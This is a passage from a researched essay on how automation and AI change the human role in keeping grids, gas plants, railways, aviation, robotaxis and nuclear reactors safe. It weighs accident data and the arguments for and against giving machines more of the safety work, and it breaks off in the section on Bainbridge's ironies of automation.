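# The human role in the safety of energy and transport infrastructure under automation and AI

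## What people do for safety, and what automation takes over

Power grids, gas plants, railways, airports and roads are critical infrastructure, which means that their failure endangers many people or stops essential services. People help keep these systems safe by watching them, working out what has gone wrong, stepping in, making repairs, planning ahead and learning from earlier failures. Machines took over parts of this work long ago, starting with simple devices such as spring-loaded valves. Software that learns from data is now used for tasks that once needed a person's judgement, such as finding the likely cause of a fault or drafting a risk assessment. Engineers, psychologists, regulators and companies disagree about whether this weakens the human contribution to safety, partly because they mean different things by automation, AI and the human role.

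### A pressure alarm in a gas plant

Suppose a vessel in a gas-processing plant normally runs at 60 bar, about sixty times atmospheric pressure. Its outlet valve sticks half shut while gas keeps flowing in, and the pressure starts to rise.

Automation does most of the detection. A transmitter on the vessel measures the pressure every second or so, and the control system sounds an alarm in the control room if the reading exceeds 66 bar. By then, an automatic control loop has sent the outlet valve several commands to open wider, without effect. An operator, a person who runs the system from day to day, sees the alarm on a screen. A second operator, walking round the plant, may have noticed ten minutes earlier that the pipework sounded odd.

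The operator then has to work out whether the pressure is really rising or the transmitter has failed. The control system shows a graph of the last hour and a list of other alarms, and newer software may rank the probable causes. The operator checks a second transmitter and the flow downstream, and radios the colleague outside to read the gauge on the vessel itself. The operator may also remember that a crew worked on that valve yesterday, which may not be recorded in the control system's data.

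The operator can cut the flow of gas into the vessel, send gas to the flare (a stack where the plant burns off gas it cannot hold) or shut the plant down. A shutdown protects the vessel best, but it interrupts supply, and restarting a gas plant has hazards of its own. The operator decides which to do as long as the pressure stays below a second, higher limit.

The operator clicks a command, and compressed air moves the inlet valve. If the pressure reaches 70 bar first, a separate safety system closes the inlet automatically. If that fails, at 75 bar the pressure overcomes the spring holding a relief valve shut, and the gas escapes to the flare.

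Recovery takes the longest, and it is the stage where machines do the least. They supply a log of pressures and alarms, and people do the rest. A maintenance worker takes the valve apart to find out why it stuck. An engineer checks whether other valves of the same make have the same fault, and whether an alarm at 66 bar left enough time to respond. A manager decides whether to restart today or wait for a spare part. Months later, a government inspector may read the record and ask why nobody had tested the valve since the spring.

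Long before the alarm, engineers had chosen the limits, maintenance workers had tested the transmitters, managers had decided how many operators would be on shift, and inspectors had checked that the company had done what it promised. Each of these tasks is a safety function if it prevents, detects, stops or limits an accident, whether a person or a machine performs it.

Some safety functions act as layers of protection, independent barriers between a fault and an accident. If the vessel's control loop fails, three layers remain: the operator's response to the alarm, the automatic shutdown and the relief valve. Engineers estimate how often all the layers will fail by multiplying the frequency of the initial fault by each layer's probability of failure. In an invented example, the outlet valve sticks once a year, operators miss or mishandle one alarm in ten, and the shutdown system and relief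 valve each fail one time in a hundred. The pressure then gets past all three layers once in 100,000 years (1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 per year).

That answer depends heavily on the layers being independent. Suppose that the alarm and the shutdown system share one transmitter, and that the shutdown usually fails because the transmitter's reading has frozen. The operator then hears no alarm either, so the operator's layer adds no protection, and the estimate worsens to once in 10,000 years. The calculation also includes only the operator's response to an alarm, with an assumed success rate of nine in ten. It leaves out any protection from the operator hearing an odd noise or remembering yesterday's repair.

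### Two ways of describing automation

In *Automation*, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses the word very broadly to include everything that machines can do for people faster, more accurately or more efficiently than people could do it directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, *Automation* (2003), is narrower and requires a device or system to independently accomplish a function that a human formerly carried out. The word "formerly" could exclude automatic shutdown at a new plant that has had it from the first day, because no person ever did that job there. It is simpler to use "automation" for any case where a machine does a task that a person did or could do.

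The best-known way of grading it has an unlikely origin. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles that search for objects and handle them with mechanical arms. They wanted to describe how an operator on the surface and a computer could divide the work, and they proposed ten levels. In the wording that later became standard, the levels run roughly as follows:

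1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears of it.
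10. It selects and performs every action, and takes no account of the person.

One plant can use several levels of automation at once. Software that advises the gas plant's operator to cut the inflow is at level 4, while the shutdown at 70 bar, which closes the inlet and then displays a message, is at level 7. The step from level 5 to level 6 is important because a busy operator who does nothing prevents the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

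The ten levels mostly concern who selects an action and who carries it out, and they cover little of the work that comes before, such as gathering and interpreting readings. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and proposed that designers could automate each stage to a different degree.

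| Stage | Energy | Transport |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Meters send voltage and frequency readings from substations to a grid control room | Radar follows the positions of aircraft for air traffic controllers |
| Analysing information | Software calculates which power lines would overload if one more line failed | Software projects flight paths forward and warns that two aircraft will come too close |
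| Deciding | A dispatch program selects the power stations that should raise their output | A collision-avoidance unit on board selects "climb" or "descend" for the pilots |
| Acting | A protective relay opens a circuit breaker after a short circuit | A train-protection system applies the brakes when a train exceeds its permitted speed |

The relay in this table completes all four stages in a fraction of a second. The collision-avoidance unit covers three of them and, on most aircraft, leaves the flying to the pilots. Splitting the task into stages shows dependence on machines that a single number for the level of automation can hide. For example, a grid operator may make every decision and still depend on a machine for all the information behind those decisions. How well people can monitor such a machine and step in when it fails is a separate and difficult question.

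Sheridan and Verplank's scale has attracted plenty of criticism, some of it for not doing things it was never meant to do. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that they proposed the levels to counter a popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and did not intend them as guidance for designers. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, repeats that remark and objects that a single line from human control to full automation implies that every gain in automation takes away some human control. He thinks designers came to believe this, and he points out that the car industry's six levels of driving automation have the same form.

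Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposes rating automation and human control on two separate axes, so that a design can score high on both. His example is the surgical robot, which is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control over an incision. He accepts that some tasks, such as those performed by airbags and anti-lock brakes, leave no time for a person to intervene. The shutdown at 70 bar is probably another such task. Automation therefore comes at the expense of human control in some tasks, but designers can avoid that trade-off in others.

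The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning are more critical. They question whether levels of automation predict anything useful for design, and describe such frameworks as suffering "a crisis of confidence". Their doubt about prediction seems fair, since one cannot tell whether people will work well with a system just from knowing that it is at level 6. The levels are still useful as a vocabulary for stating who makes the final decision on an action.

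### What engineers can specify and test in advance

The levels and stages of automation do not distinguish a relay from a neural network, since either might act first and inform the operator afterwards. But engineers can know very different things about the two before putting them into service, and that difference matters more for safety than how sophisticated the device appears.

Fixed logic follows rules that an engineer wrote. Suppose the gas plant closes its inlet valve when at least two of three transmitters read above 70 bar. Each transmitter reads either above the limit or not, so there are eight combinations, four of which should close the valve. A technician can try all eight in an afternoon, and the logic will give the same results next year unless somebody changes it or a part breaks. Large programs have far too many combinations to test them all, but people can still check the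 programs' behaviour against a written rule.

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples, so engineers don't have to write it. They choose the examples, such as vibration recordings from healthy and failing compressors, and a measure of success, and the program adjusts itself until it sorts the examples well. They then test it on new recordings. A good result might be catching 95 of 100 failing bearings, but that rate holds at the plant only as long as conditions there resemble the recordings. A new type of compressor or a different mix of gas can make the program less accurate without any visible fault, a problem known as model drift. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from the American and Australian cybersecurity authorities (CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate), lists drift among the main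 risks of using AI in the computers that run physical equipment. It also lists AI that bypasses safety processes.

Marsden and Steyer (2025) argue in *AI and safety management* that the established methods for assuring conventional software do not apply to large neural networks, because these networks are opaque, can give different outputs for the same input, and can go on learning from new data. Certification depends on a technology continuing to behave as it did when it was certified. In the opening chapter of *Managing Future Challenges for Safety*, edited by Laroche, Bieder and Villena-López (2022), Corinne Bieder and Jesús Villena-López argue that nobody can assume this of AI, because its performance is designed to change.

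That last claim is too general, because an operating company can freeze a model once training ends, and many do. A frozen model will not change its behaviour in service, and engineers can often make its output repeatable too. But freezing does not give engineers a rule they can read and check. Certification is therefore hardest for systems that keep learning in service, but nearly all large networks are opaque, even when frozen.

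Generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are even harder to test. They produce text, images or computer code in response to requests in ordinary language, so engineers cannot list all the possible inputs or outputs. The outputs are also hard to check. It is harder to judge whether a draft risk assessment is complete than whether a bearing has failed, because the judgment takes an expert, and two experts may disagree. Chambers, in a paper for the process-safety conference Hazards 35, reports wide use of such tools to support risk assessment.

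An AI agent is a generative model with access to tools and a goal to pursue over several steps. In the gas plant, it might read the alarm log, look up the valve's repair history, order a spare part and lower a pressure setting. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so testers can try scenarios but cannot cover every sequence. Engineers can, however, specify in advance which tools the agent may use and within what limits. A few lines of fixed logic can refuse any pressure setting above 62 bar, whatever the agent's reasoning. Shneiderman recommends guards of this type, which check that a program receives permissible inputs and produces only acceptable results. Engineers can test the guard even where they cannot test the agent, but it protects only against errors that its designer thought of.

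The word "intelligent" is too loose to be of much use, since sales brochures apply it to all four kinds of system. *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body, defines AI as software that solves problems nobody specifically programmed it to solve. This reasonably excludes fixed logic, but it is unclear whether it covers the compressor model, which engineers built for exactly one problem without writing its rule. Defining AI as software whose behaviour comes largely from data avoids this difficulty. That definition includes the compressor model, the chatbot and the agent, without implying that any of them is cleverer or safer than fixed logic that relies on two out of three transmitters.

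### Complying and adapting

High-risk industries have long tried to specify in advance how people should act, as they do for machines. Laroche and colleagues call this the dominant safety model, and Bieder and Villena-López explain in their chapter how it works. Experts try to anticipate every dangerous situation and prepare a safe response to each. Laws, company rules and detailed procedures prescribe these responses, and everyone from the manager to the operator is supposed to carry them out. When something unanticipated happens, the experts treat it as a gap in their model of the risks, fill the gap and consider the model complete again.

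The model has loosened somewhat since the 1990s, when many industries began to adopt safety management systems. In these formal systems, a company identifies its own risks, chooses its own measures and uses experience to revise both. An outsider must still be able to audit the system and see who is accountable for what, and the model still rests on the belief that enough foresight brings uncertainty close to zero.

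Bieder and Villena-López call this safety "as demonstrated" and contrast it with safety as practised. Studies of actual work repeatedly find that operators do more than follow procedures and that managers rely on more than the formal process. Both adapt the work to conditions that the rules and the design did not foresee. Companies differ in how openly they admit this. For some, the safety management system is paperwork that a consultant wrote. Others expect surprises and prepare people to cope with them, while keeping up a formal demonstration of safety for the auditors.

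The operator is thus told both to follow procedures and to use judgment, which Jean Pariès, in the volume's closing chapter, calls the demand for a "compliant yet intelligent operator". In the gas plant, the procedure for high pressure might require the operator to reduce the inflow. A compliant operator does so, but an intelligent one first telephones the plant upstream, having heard that it is starting a compressor this morning and cannot take a sudden change. An auditor can confirm from the log that the operator reduced the inflow, but the call leaves no trace. If the call had gone badly, the operator might have had to explain why it was not in the procedure.

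Designers automating a job start from its description on file, which is the demonstrated version. The tasks it records are the easiest to automate, and work that nobody wrote down can be lost without anyone deciding to remove it. How much is lost in practice is an empirical question that the contrast between the two versions of safety does not settle.

### What a challenge to the human role can mean

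People who warn that AI challenges the human role in safety may mean any of three changes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Automation and AI may mean fewer people, as in a metro without drivers, a cockpit with one pilot instead of two, or a substation that nobody visits for weeks. This is the easiest change to count. It may be good or bad for safety, depending on what those people did and whether anything else now does it.

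Automation may leave the people who remain less able to act, even where staffing stays the same. Shneiderman cites the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice with a full crew on board. An automatic system relied on a single sensor, the pilots' manual did not describe it, and the pilots had no training in how to override it. More broadly, Pariès forecasts that errors by frontline operators will cause fewer and fewer accidents in normal operation and in emergencies that designers planned for, but that operators' capacity to take control in situations beyond the design basis, meaning those for which nobody designed the system, will shrink drastically. He calls both forecasts conjectures. They are compatible, and quoting only one gives a one-sided picture.

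Or they may mean that people lose authority or responsibility. In *Safety in the Digital Age*, Le Coze and Antonsen ask how algorithms redistribute the power to decide in systems such as aviation, railways, pipelines, dams and grids. Programmers of these systems can decide in advance what someone on shift used to decide. Responsibility does not have to move with authority. Pariès thinks the burden of responsibility should pass from the users of automated systems to their designers, unless the designers persuade everyone that the operator is always "in charge". If they succeed, an operator may be held responsible for decisions that a machine has in effect already made.

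There are three views in the debate about how automation and AI affect safety. The first is that machines should do more of the safety work. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) attributed the reasoning behind this view to designers, who see people as unreliable and inefficient and think a system is better off without them. The second is that safety still depends on people. Bainbridge replied that designers' expectations can also be mistaken, and that automation leaves operators with the tasks designers could not automate. The third is that people's role changes, and whether risk falls or rises depends on the organisation. Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, takes a similar position in *Artificial intelligence is also a risk factor* (2025), which calls for people, technology and organisation to develop together and places the final responsibility with management.

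## The view that machines should do more of the safety work

The case for giving machines more of the safety work runs in four steps:

1. People contribute to most accidents.
2. Machines react faster than people, and they do not get tired, distracted or drunk.
3. Where machines have taken over a safety function, accidents have fallen.
4. Relying less on people will therefore reduce harm.

The argument that machines should do more of the safety work is about the work done by the person on shift, at the controls or at the wheel. Hardly anyone who makes it wants to remove people altogether. Most of the evidence for it comes from machines far simpler than a neural network.

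The opening step is less secure than it sounds, because safety researchers dispute what tallies of "human error" measure. But the argument can rest on a weaker claim, that a particular machine would have stopped a known share of accidents. British railways offer an unusually good figure of this kind. In *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, Evans (2020) classified all 81 fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns between 1967 and 2019 by whether automatic train protection, equipment that brakes a train when its driver fails to, could have prevented them. It could have prevented 32, about two in five, which is less than "most" but a large share for one type of device.

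### Faults that leave no time for a person

The speed advantage of machines is clearest on a power grid. When a tree falls against a high-voltage line, the short circuit draws a very large current. Protective relays compare the current and voltage with set limits and open the circuit breakers at both ends of the line. On Britain's 400-kilovolt network, the whole sequence should take about 80 milliseconds. A person waiting for a light to come on needs around 250 milliseconds just to press a button, and a control room operator who isn't waiting for one particular signal would take longer.

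The difference matters because a generator near the short circuit cannot send its power out until the fault is cleared. The turbine keeps driving it, so the rotor speeds up and its angle runs ahead of the rest of the grid. In the simplest textbook model the extra angle is ½at², where a is the rotor's angular acceleration and t is the time since the fault began. For a large machine at full output on a 50-hertz grid, a might be 39 radians per second squared. The rotor then gains 7 degrees in 80 milliseconds and 70 degrees in 250. If it started 30 degrees ahead, it can gain only about 50 more before it falls out of step with the grid, and it reaches that point after roughly 0.21 seconds, before any person could intervene.

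Nobody disputes that machines react faster than people, but this is a weaker reason to give them more of the safety work than it seems. Machines already do nearly all the tasks that have to happen within a second. Many of the decisions people still make in control rooms allow minutes, such as the gas-plant operator's choice between cutting the inflow and using the flare. Speed matters little for those decisions, so the case for giving them to machines has to rest on the accident record.

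### Trains that brake by themselves

For decades most British trains had only a warning system. A horn sounded in the cab as the train approached a signal at caution or danger, and the brakes came on unless the driver pressed a button to cancel the horn. A driver who pressed it could carry on past a red light. In 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and collided head-on with an express, killing 31 people. The commuter train's driver had cancelled three of these alerts, according to *Right Track 41*, an article from RSSB, the rail industry's standards body.

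The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which the railway introduced from 2000, does not depend on the driver's attention. Transmitters between the rails become live when the signal is red, and a train that runs over them brakes automatically. Another pair, some way before the signal, triggers the brakes if the train is approaching too fast. When the system brakes a train, it takes control away from the driver for at least a minute (Rail Engineer, *TPWS a retrospective*). A minister told Parliament that drivers cannot switch it off (Hansard, 2003).

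TPWS is a cheaper alternative to full automatic train protection. It protects the riskier signals and junctions, while the full system supervises a train's speed continuously. ORR (2025), a strategy document from Britain's rail regulator, says that a public inquiry recommended TPWS as a stopgap for no more than ten years. TPWS is still the legal minimum, as the law forbids running a train without one system or the other (ORR, *Train protection systems*).

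Grouping Evans's counts into three periods gives the following picture, with rates per billion train-kilometres in brackets.

| Period | Train-km (billions) | Fatal accidents that train protection could prevent | Other fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1981 | 6.56 | 21 (3.2) | 28 (4.3) |
| 1982–2001 | 8.74 | 11 (1.3) | 19 (2.2) |
| 2002–2019 | 10.01 | 0 (0) | 2 (0.2) |

The rate in the last column, which people quote less than the zero, fell by about nine-tenths between the second period and the third. Train protection by definition did not contribute to that fall, so other changes must have been making the railway safer at the same time.

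One can roughly correct for this using Evans's estimate that fatal accidents of all these kinds fell by 7.4% a year per train-kilometre. If the preventable ones had kept falling at that pace from their level in 1992–2001, the railway would have had about three between 2002 and 2019. With three expected, there would be none about one time in 25 by chance alone. So the record of deaths is evidence for train protection, but much weaker evidence than a bare comparison of 32 with zero suggests.

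Across Europe, accidents in which a train had passed a red signal fell from 40% of fatal collisions and derailments in the 1990s to 21% in the 2010s, according to ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021), a summary of another paper by Evans. The overall accident rate fell by 5.6% a year, according to a summary from PACTS, a British road and rail safety group. Together, these figures imply that red-signal accidents fell by about 80% over twenty years and all other accidents by a little under 60%. Evans attributes the difference to the spread of train protection.

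British estimates of risk, as opposed to deaths, support the same conclusion. A risk assessment of the Chiltern route on ORR's website estimates that TPWS and other measures together cut the risk from trains passing red signals by 90%. Hansard records a 70% drop in the most serious cases within 18 months, not all of it attributed to TPWS. TPWS has very likely saved lives, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from that of other measures.

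### Collision avoidance in the air

Airliners carry a similar last-resort device, a collision-avoidance unit, which sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. The delay in each reply gives the other aircraft's distance, and the reply contains its altitude. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left. For example, two airliners 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots will meet in 40 seconds. The unit first alerts the pilots to the traffic. Then, between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude, it issues an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have units, the units exchange messages so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

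In the United States, mid-air collisions killed 144 people at San Diego in 1978 and 82 at Cerritos, near Los Angeles, in 1986. Congress then required airliners with more than 30 seats to carry the unit by the end of 1993. No US airliner of that size had another fatal mid-air collision until January 2025, when an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. They collided about 300 feet up, where the unit gives no climb or descend instructions because an order to descend so near the ground could cause a crash.

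The thirty-one-year gap is impressive, but two disasters are weak evidence for the earlier rate. The aviation authority also tightened the rules on transponders around busy airports in those years, so the gap cannot be due entirely to the units.

People who hold this view often cite the 2002 collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend, and seconds later the aircraft's collision-avoidance unit signalled them to climb. They followed the controller. The crew of a cargo jet followed their own unit and also descended, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. If both crews had followed their units, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other. Under international rules, pilots must now follow the unit when it conflicts with the controller, and on some newer Airbus aircraft the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself.

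Überlingen is weaker evidence against people in general. The company running the control centre had left one controller covering two screens while technicians worked on the system that would normally have warned him. He was wrong where the machine on board was right, but his managers had made his error much more likely.

### Driverless metros

Train protection and collision avoidance systems step in when a person has already made a mistake. Some metro lines go further and run trains with no staff on board, so there is no driver to make a mistake. Engineers grade metros by how much of the driver's work is automated.

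| Grade | What the automation does | What staff on the train do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Drive by sight |
| 1 | Brakes the train if it exceeds a limit | Drive |
| 2 | Drives between stations | Start the train, work the doors, watch the track |
| 3 | Drives, with nobody in the cab | Work the doors, handle emergencies |
| 4 | Drives, works the doors and handles many faults | No staff need be on board |

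Kobe and Lille opened grade 4 lines in the early 1980s, and dozens of cities now have them. Paris converted its oldest metro line, which had run with drivers since 1900.

These lines have had few serious accidents, and nobody died in the three described here. In Osaka in 1993, an unattended train failed to stop at a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire caused a train to leave a terminus in the wrong direction, and at least 14 people were hurt. A 2021 collision in Kuala Lumpur also injured more than 200 people, but one of the trains was being driven manually. A staff member was driving it empty when it ran head-on into an automatic train carrying passengers.

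This is a good record, but it does not isolate the effect of removing drivers, because driverless lines tend to be newer and better equipped than crewed ones. Many have platform-edge doors, which keep passengers off the track whether or not the train has a driver and can also be installed on crewed lines. A fair test would compare driverless and crewed lines of the same age with the same equipment.

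Grade 2 may be the most problematic level of automation. The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from RAIB, Britain's rail accident investigators, describes a death at Stratford, on London's Jubilee line, where a person fell onto the track and was later struck by trains. The case raised questions about how well the operators of automatic trains stay attentive. Andrew Hall, the chief inspector, observes that railways automate whatever is cheap to automate and leave the rest to a person, and that people cope badly when a critical task follows a long spell with little stimulation. Someone who favours machines can accept all of this and conclude that the railway should have gone beyond grade 2.

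### Driverless cars against human drivers

The machines so far run mostly on fixed logic. For software that has learned much of its task from data, the largest safety record belongs to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes a running comparison with human drivers, which gives these rates per million miles:

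| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

There were 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. All these figures count crashes regardless of fault. The bottom row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark.

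The benchmark comes from police reports of crashes involving ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for the injury crashes that are never reported to police, about 32% of the total. The serious-injury comparison has no such allowance, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

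These figures are Waymo's own, although its researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, provides an outside check. The institute's researchers took the crashes that companies had reported to the government from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial scrapes, and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

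The advantage varied between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The check is also only partly independent, because it relied on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

It is still unclear how Waymo compares with human drivers on deaths alone. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so average drivers covering Waymo's distance would cause only about three deaths, too few for a firm comparison.

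Critics often complain that the benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that these people are part of the traffic its cars are joining, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. That seems a fair reply for road safety. But including them limits how far the result applies to a cockpit or a grid control room, where the machine would replace a trained and tested professional and would have to improve on a much better human record.

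### Reactors that need no operator

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops, at about 6% of full power at first and around 1% a few hours later. At most existing plants, pumps must remove this heat, and operators may have to step in if the pumps fail. Some newer designs rely on natural processes instead. Water flows down by gravity or circulates because warm water rises, control rods drop into the core when the electricity fails, or the core is small enough to lose its heat through the vessel wall. In 2023 engineers at Shidao Bay in China cut the power to the cooling systems of two gas-cooled reactors, each producing 200 megawatts of heat, and both cooled down without anyone intervening.

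The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now has a legal category, the "self-reliant-mitigation facility", for nuclear plants that can meet their safety criteria without human action. The category is in Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors that took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules, lists the conditions. A plant must meet its safety criteria and pass its risk assessment without relying on any human action, and its designers may not assign any required safety function to people. Its safety features must withstand credible staff mistakes, including failures to act, and must not need manual operation when equipment fails. Its layers of protection must be adequate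 without important human actions.

The regulation in force in mid-2026 does not allow such a plant to run unstaffed. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires enough operators to monitor every fuelled reactor continually and to keep someone responsible for the plant at all times. The operators must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are working, and must have access to a qualified engineer for situations that procedures and training do not cover.

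Licensing is simpler than at other plants. Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*, a general licence covers anyone who holds the job and observes the conditions, so the NRC does not license each operator individually. But eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* requires NRC-approved training, practice at real or simulated controls, and repeat examinations. An operator who fails an examination must stay off duty until they retrain and pass. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* adds that operators must be competent to judge emergency conditions, direct maintenance crews and notify the authorities.

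Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, a plant may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action would clearly be enough, but one of these operators must approve the departure first. The rule therefore keeps a person for accidents outside the safety analysis, even though this category of plant is assumed to need no one for the accidents within it.

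One commenter on the draft rules thought it excessive to require simulators for people with no safety functions, while New York State asked for licences and medical standards similar to those of other reactor operators. The NRC rejected both objections in its reply to public comments (NRC 2026). It said medical standards could be looser because these operators are not expected to have a role in fulfilling safety functions.

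In the same document, the NRC refused a commenter's request to add "digital software/controls" to the list of features that can qualify a plant. It wanted highly robust mechanisms, such as inherent features of the design or engineered protection against human error. It added elsewhere that the test was whether safe operation relies on the operator, "not how autonomous the facility is". These plants therefore support the view that a plant can be safe without an operator's action, but they are poor evidence for handing that action to AI.

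In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, the consultancy engineers Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) hold that passive measures, which rely on physics, are highly preferable but cannot deal with all accident scenarios, so powered systems or people have to fill the gaps. They worry most about the handover between machine and person. They cite a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One in which staff did not properly complete a switch from automatic to manual control of a control rod, and reactor power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. On their five-level scale, this hazard arises only at the two levels where person and machine share control. Level 5, full autonomy, would avoid it, but they rule that out as impractical for nuclear plants.

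### Objections and replies

Critics point out that the successes come from prepared places. Metros run on closed tracks, and Waymo chooses its cities, none of which has had much snow. Supporters usually reply that fencing a track is itself a very effective safety measure, and that Waymo's benchmark comes from the same places where its cars drive. This answers the charge of unfair comparison, but the results may still not carry over to unprepared places.

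Less obviously, most of these machines can make a situation safe by stopping. A relay disconnects a line, a train brakes, a reactor shuts down, and a robotaxi can usually pull over. An aircraft in flight cannot do this, and a grid blacks out when relays disconnect too many lines. The records of machines that can stop are therefore weak evidence about systems that have no safe way to do so.

Driverless cars also rely on remote staff. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe a service with no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely". This is accurate about driving, but a car that cannot interpret a scene can request advice from remote staff, and a power cut in San Francisco showed how many cars may do so at once. Waymo's defenders can argue that the software is responsible for the low crash rate, because a remote adviser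 cannot help in the last second before a crash. They are probably right about collisions, but the staff still perform a safety function that crash rates per mile do not measure.

The oldest objection is Bainbridge's, that automation shifts human error to the people who design and maintain the machine. In Washington in 2009, the metro's automatic control system failed to detect a stationary train because of a faulty track circuit, and sent another train into the back of it, killing nine people. Investigators found that the operating company had not made sure its staff used a test that would have detected the fault. At Talerddig in Wales in October 2024, two passenger trains met head-on at about 30 mph and a passenger died. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch attributes this to slippery rails, the speed of one train's approach and the failure of that train's sanding equipment, which should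 have improved its grip. Automatic braking depends on grip as much as a driver's braking does, and a train-protection strategy from Railway Gazette includes a warning about this limit.

Accidents have not always fallen after automation. Evans records that fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles at British level crossings rose from 16 in 1977–1981 to 30 in 1982–1986. He cautiously suggests that replacing staffed crossings with certain automatic types may have contributed. This is the most direct counterexample to the claim that accidents fall when machines take over, though the same paper also provides the best evidence for that claim.

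People who favour machines can reasonably argue that design mistakes are easier to catch and correct than driving mistakes. An engineer has months to find a mistake and colleagues to check the work, while a driver may have two seconds. Once someone finds a design fault, the company can correct it in every unit, whereas a lesson that one driver learns stays largely with that driver. However, every unit has the fault until someone finds it.

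Supporters of this view can also point to the risks of relying on people. RAIB describes a series of incidents since 2022 in which British train drivers misread the signals at a junction and accelerated as if the route ahead were straight. In the first two, the trains took the turn at two to three times the permitted speed, and one almost overturned. Hall criticises the railway for relying completely on drivers to react correctly to an indicator at these junctions, and he expects universal automatic train protection to be "a very long way off".

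## The view that safety still depends on people

People who hold this view accept that drivers misread signals and that pilots make fatal mistakes, but they dispute that machines should therefore take over. They argue that automation leaves people with a harder job than before, and that accident records omit nearly everything people do to keep operations running normally. The first claim is more than forty years old and rests mostly on reasoning rather than data. The second is supported by data, mainly from aviation, but the figure its supporters quote most often is much weaker evidence than it appears.

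### The job that automation leaves

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about process plants, with some examples from the cockpit. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one might expect.

Lisanne Bainbridge's argument in "Ironies of Automation" starts from designers' mistakes. She could not say how common these were, because people who had collected the data were reluctant to publish numbers that were hard to interpret.

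Operators may be left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that designers could not automate, and with little support for doing them. Most of these tasks involve monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from automation is harder than the operator's old work. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and overcorrects, so the process swings around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. Something is also likely to be wrong with the plant when the operator takes over, so the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge concludes that the operator needs more skill than average at that point, and a lighter workload.

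Diagnosis has the same problem. People retain knowledge of a process by using it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. To diagnose a fault, they also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm does not have time to do this.

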